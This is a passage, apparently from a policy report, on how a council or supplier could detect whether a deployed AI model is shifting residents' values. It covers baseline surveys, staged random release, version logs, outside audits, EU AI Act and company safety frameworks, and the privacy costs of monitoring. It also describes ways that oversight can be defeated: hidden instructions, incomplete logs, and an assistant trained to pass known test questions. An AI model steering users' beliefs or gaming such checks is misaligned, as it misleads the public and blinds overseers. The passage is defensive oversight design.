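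An overseer therefore needs influences that differ from the ones she is judging, since nobody can be free of influence. A privacy campaigner from another country has her own biases, but she is more likely to notice that four arguments for privacy are missing.

People influenced by the same assistant may also have learned something true from it. If it taught officials the correct burglary figures, they may now be better judges of cameras, and the council can check those figures without relying on anyone's approval. The council can't check in the same way whether safety matters more than privacy, so on that question it depends more on finding people who learned to think about it without the assistant.

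## Building detection into the oversight of deployed systems

The council would have much better evidence if it had asked residents for their views before anyone used the assistant, and had given the assistant to half of the region's towns first. It can't do either now, but a council or supplier planning a new service can do both. The table lists the parts of such a design in the order they would begin.

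| Part of the design | What it helps to exclude | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, prediction and thresholds | Trends that began before the assistant arrived | Two surveys before launch |
| Release in random order | Events that affected every town, such as a crime wave | Some towns wait |
| Standing panel questioned without AI | Fake participants, concealed dissent and changes in who lives in the city | Interviews every few months |
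| Version logs matched to opinion data | An unplanned lean in the assistant | Keeping old versions in working order |
| Outside access to records | Deliberate steering | Risk to trade secrets and private conversations |
| A body that can order changes | Nothing by itself, though its orders can serve as tests | Disruption to a useful service |

None of these parts shows directly that good reasons persuaded residents. To check this, the council would still need the tests of endorsement, such as disclosure and the best opposing case.

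### Before launch

The council should survey residents at least twice before launch, because a single survey can't show a trend. If support for safety was 53% two years before launch and 55% at launch, the council could expect about 57% two years later without the assistant. The surveys should cover perhaps 20 values, since nobody knows in advance which ones the assistant will affect. They should also collect some answers in residents' own words, as a baseline for how varied their reasons are. At £40 an interview, two surveys of 2,000 people would cost £160,000.

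The council should then publish a prediction that accounts for events that could also change opinion. Suppose past surveys suggest that every 10% rise in burglary adds one point to support for safety. If burglary rises by 30% after launch, the prediction rises three points to 60%, and a result of 85% leaves 25 points unexplained. Without a published prediction, a council that likes the result can attribute it to the rise in burglary and not investigate further. The prediction is useless if its range is too wide, because a range of 40% to 90% would fit almost any result.

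A threshold commits the council to a specific action if a measurement passes a set level. Suppose the council compares 1,000 residents who have the assistant with 1,000 who don't, and support in both groups is near 50%. Even if the assistant has no effect, chance will produce a gap of more than 4.4 points one time in 20. If the council asks 20 questions four times a year and acts on every gap that large, it will have about four false alarms a year.

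The council could raise the threshold to about 7.6 points, which would keep the chance of a false alarm in any year to about 5%. But a real shift of six points would then pass the threshold only 23% of the time. A better rule is to repeat the question with new samples whenever a gap exceeds 4.4 points, and to act only if the second gap also exceeds 4.4 points in the same direction. That would produce about one false alarm every ten years and catch a six-point shift 59% of the time. These figures assume that residents' answers are independent, so the council would need larger samples to allow for similarities between neighbours.

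The council also needs a threshold for the assistant's answers, because they can favour one side long before residents' opinions change. For example, on questions about which of two things matters more, it could require that neither side gets more than 55% of the arguments across 200 test conversations. Exceeding that limit would trigger an inspection of the assistant's instructions, whatever residents currently think.

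### Releasing the assistant in stages

A supplier that serves 200 towns could divide them at random into four groups of 50 and launch its assistant in one group every six months. The last group would be without the assistant for the first 18 months and could serve as a comparison. A difference in views between early and late towns would suggest that the assistant, rather than something national like a crime wave, had caused it. It would not show whether the assistant had given people good reasons, steered them or passed on an unintended bias.

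Gradual release is already normal practice for other reasons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a company expanding access in steps as it monitors what happens after release. The extra requirements here are the lottery and the opinion survey. The main drawbacks are that some towns have to wait and the supplier loses their fees while they do.

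Comparing towns that get the assistant early with towns that get it late will understate its effect if people in the late towns already use a similar assistant at work or get their news from neighbours in the early towns. Once every town has the assistant, the supplier can continue the comparison by also releasing each major update to towns in random order, so that some towns are always one version behind.

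### Following residents and versions

After launch, the council needs a panel of verified residents it can interview repeatedly. People should write the questions, conduct the interviews in person and sort the answers without the assistant's help. Each round should include a list experiment to detect concealed dissent and ask which assistants residents use and how often. Interviewing 2,000 people four times a year at £40 per interview would cost £320,000 a year.

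Dropout can make such a panel misleading. Suppose 1,100 members put safety first and 900 put privacy first, and nobody changes their mind. If 5% of the safety supporters and 10% of the privacy supporters leave before each round, about 730 and 387 will remain after eight rounds. Measured support for safety will have risen from 55% to 65%. People who dislike surveillance may well be more likely to leave a panel that records their values, so the council should report who left and what they last said. Answering the same questions every few months may also make members think harder about privacy than their neighbours do. A new sample each year, drawn from people who have never been on the panel, would show whether this has happened.

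The supplier's change log should cover the model, its standing instructions, its filters and the sources it searches, and record when each change reached each town. An analyst can then check whether opinion moved after a particular change. But if the supplier updates the assistant every fortnight, any shift in opinion will come within two weeks of an update, so the timing can't show that the update caused the shift unless some towns got it later than others. Storing the log is cheap, but keeping old versions usable for comparison costs more.

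Logs can also be incomplete, as the published history of Grok's prompts was. Outside investigators therefore need access to the live system, the training objectives and the supplier's internal tests. If they find no instruction or objective that favours safety, and the live system's behaviour matches the records, the supplier is much less likely to have steered the system deliberately, though an intruder or a dishonest employee may have done so without leaving a record. Investigators can fail too, especially if the supplier chooses and pays them or shows them only a special test version.

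Someone must also be able to act on the results. In this city that could be an independent tribunal. It shouldn't be the council, which cites the 85% to support its cameras, or the supplier, which wants to keep the contract. The tribunal could order the supplier to publish an instruction, remove a lean, send residents the arguments they missed, or withdraw the assistant. It should have the milder options because it would probably hesitate to withdraw a service that residents rely on. Removing a lean from a random half of towns first would also test the lean's effect.

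Withdrawal doesn't restore anyone's earlier values, so the tribunal should also be able to stop the council from citing the 85% until residents have heard the other side.

### Choices that change the risk

The supplier can reduce the need for detection by personalising the assistant to each writer. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* compares shared and personalised assistants in a mathematical model, where λ is how strongly each writer conforms to the assistant, from 0 to 1, and ρ is how far each writer's own assistant learns from that writer instead of from everybody. In the long run, a shared assistant preserves a fraction 1 − λ of the gap between two writers' preferred styles, while personalised assistants preserve (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). If λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, a shared assistant preserves 50% of the gap and personalised ones preserve 83%.

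If everyone conforms to the same degree, these gaps are the same size whether or not a shared assistant learns from its users. Learning only moves the common style towards what users prefer. However, the model covers wording and leaves out confidence. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, an assistant that learns from its users can make them surer of a view without any new evidence. For beliefs and values, it is safer if the assistant learns from residents only at announced updates, which investigators can examine.

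Personalised assistants are also much harder to inspect. If a supplier runs a separate version for each resident and one version in 200 misleads its user, an investigator who tests 100 versions at random has a 61% chance of missing all the misleading ones. If personalised assistants do preserve differences in values, they might do so only by telling each resident what she already thinks.

A reasonable compromise is to offer two or three assistants built on different models and randomly assign one to each new resident, who is free to switch. Random assignment makes it possible to keep comparing the assistants over time. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all the models share, which is a serious limitation because different models often make the same mistakes.

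Leaving the choice to users may not protect variety, even if they value it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models writers who gain from being easy to read, lose by departing from their own style, and gain when their style differs from other people's. Each writer ignores how her distinctiveness benefits everyone else. If being easy to read matters three times as much as either being distinctive or staying close to one's own style, then under the model's simplifying assumptions writers will keep a third of what distinguishes their style, although the group would be better off if they kept half. The researchers have not fitted the model to real writers, so it explains how people could conform too much but not how often they do.

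Another option is to show people how common an answer is. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that generates 12 answers to a user's request and plots them on a map, with similar answers close together. A yellow zone marks where most of them fall, and a slider makes the model write an answer further from that zone. Sixteen people who regularly use AI for creative tasks tried four kinds of output. Eleven said they would use the most unusual kind for at least two of the three tasks, and three said the same of the ordinary kind.

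Only four of the 16 participants understood the yellow zone before the researchers explained it, and six thought it marked the best answers. Khan and Wester call their findings suggestive because the group was so small. The city's residents could likewise take the map as advice to join the majority, or mistake it for a map of their neighbours' opinions when it only shows what the assistant tends to write. A plain sentence might work better, such as "This assistant gives most people a similar answer, which doesn't make it right", followed by the strongest argument on the other side. The slider would work poorly for questions of value, because an unusual answer about privacy isn't necessarily better reasoned. In Khan and Wester's automated tests, stronger settings also made answers less relevant to the request.

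### What the rules require

As of October 2026, neither the EU's rules nor Google DeepMind's safety framework requires anyone to measure how an assistant changes the values of a whole population. However, several of their provisions supply powers or records needed to measure this.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The text of the article, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, also requires that the distortion lead people to a decision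 they would not otherwise have taken.

Because of the word "effect", the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Telling a frightened resident a false story about a break-in could therefore break the law if it led to serious harm. The ban would be much harder to apply to a system that favours one side slightly using true arguments, or to a change in values that hasn't yet led to a decision. The article doesn't oblige anyone to look for the conduct it forbids, but a baseline and a comparison group would be very useful to a regulator trying to prove an effect on a group.

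The Code of Practice comes closer to the city's problem. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The Code also treats a model's number of users as a possible source of risk.

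A company can follow the European Commission's Code without surveying the public. For harmful manipulation, the Code requires companies to define risk levels by what a model can do. After release, they must monitor its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so they can leave out effects. Surveys and community consultations are only examples of how to gather background information. It is also unclear whether an unintended bias in a model's answers counts as harmful manipulation, because the Code's description of that risk uses the words "strategic" and "targeting".

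The Code does help with records and access. Companies must give the EU's AI Office the model's standing instructions and keep their documentation for at least ten years after release. They must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But the companies make that judgement themselves, and the duties fall on the company that supplies the underlying model. A contractor that builds the city's assistant on top of that model could add a secret instruction that wouldn't appear in the supplier's records.

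The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes broader duties but covers fewer services. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society, including negative effects on public debate and elections. Researchers approved by regulators can request internal data to study those risks. A chatbot comes under these duties only if regulators designate it, or a service that includes it, as a very large platform or search engine, so a single city's assistant would be far too small. Companies can meet the assessment requirement without tracking a population's values over time.

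Company frameworks concentrate on how models could be misused. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company describes as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. The threshold covers deliberate misuse, so an accidental lean towards safety would not count, however many people it affected. Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to the experiments in which it randomly assigned people to a manipulative model. Those experiments measured changes in study participants, not in the public that uses the product.

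Google DeepMind argues against costly security for such models partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But slow harm is easy to miss, and society can defend itself only if someone is measuring it. The company's own governance group decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

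In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive abilities, although recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) added that the company would monitor use after release for violations. These measures could catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but they would miss a gradual drift in ordinary users' values because it breaks no rules.

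OpenAI's policies still cover persuasion through the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU's Code specifies the same four risks.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. The pledges cover access and do not commit either company to survey the public. Embedded evaluators could still find evidence of intent if they can read instructions, training objectives and unpublished tests.

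### The case against monitoring values

A list of people who value privacy over safety would be dangerous if held by a council that wants cameras. Officials could use it to deny someone a job, and a later government could use it for worse. Removing names is not enough to protect panel members. If the records include each member's district (one of 20), age group (one of six), sex and choice of three assistants, there are 720 possible combinations. With 2,000 members, that leaves fewer than three people per combination on average, so a neighbour could identify many of them.

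Monitoring would also help anyone who wanted to influence the city's residents. A supplier that saw detailed results every quarter could learn which arguments work on which of them.

The council can reduce both dangers by collecting less. It could question a new anonymous sample each time and use randomised response, in which each resident tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "safety" for heads or "privacy" for tails. Nobody can tell from her answer what she thinks, but the council can still work out the overall figure, because the share who say "safety" is half the true share plus 25 points. If 52.5% say it, true support is 55%. The coins roughly double the margin of error, so the council needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

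Anonymous samples can't show whether the same residents changed their minds, so finding out requires some loss of privacy. The council could limit the loss by keeping the linked panel small and voluntary, and by asking only about values that officials cite when making decisions. A statistics office could hold the names separately and destroy them after a fixed period. The supplier and the council would see only citywide totals, after a delay.

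Officials may also use monitoring to dismiss opinions they dislike. If 85% of residents put privacy first, a council that wants cameras could claim that a chatbot had brainwashed them. Publishing the methods and thresholds before launch makes this harder, because the same rule applies whichever value gains support. The analysts could also work with the labels hidden, deciding whether support for "value A" passed the threshold before they learn which value it is. Even if the analysts found steering, the council would not be entitled to overrule residents.

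If the council published everything in advance, a supplier could train its assistant to behave well on the test questions. The council could instead publish the rules at the start, leave a sealed copy of the questions with a court, and release the questions only after each round. The sealed copy would show that nobody had changed them.

If the assistant helps residents claim benefits or get medical advice, making some towns wait 18 months for it could do more harm than a three-point drift in values. The delay is easiest to defend when the supplier couldn't launch everywhere at once anyway, because a lottery is then a fair way to decide who goes first. Otherwise, the supplier can give every town the assistant and have investigators check its answers for balance in only half the towns. This comparison can show the effect of slanted answers, but not the effect of having an assistant at all.

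Dividing authority makes abuse harder. The statistics office could run the surveys without access to the supplier's logs, an auditor could hold the logs without seeing anyone's survey answers, and the tribunal could receive findings from both. The council would pay for the work but have no power to stop it midway. This arrangement is slower and more expensive, and it offers little protection if one party appoints everyone. A law that ended the monitoring after three years unless the public voted to renew it would at least prevent the panel from becoming permanent by default.

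Where residents have good reason to distrust their government, the risks of a values panel may outweigh its benefits. Residents could still demand the parts of the design that store nothing about them. Published instructions, complete version logs and regular tests of the assistant's answers can reveal a slant without recording any resident's views.
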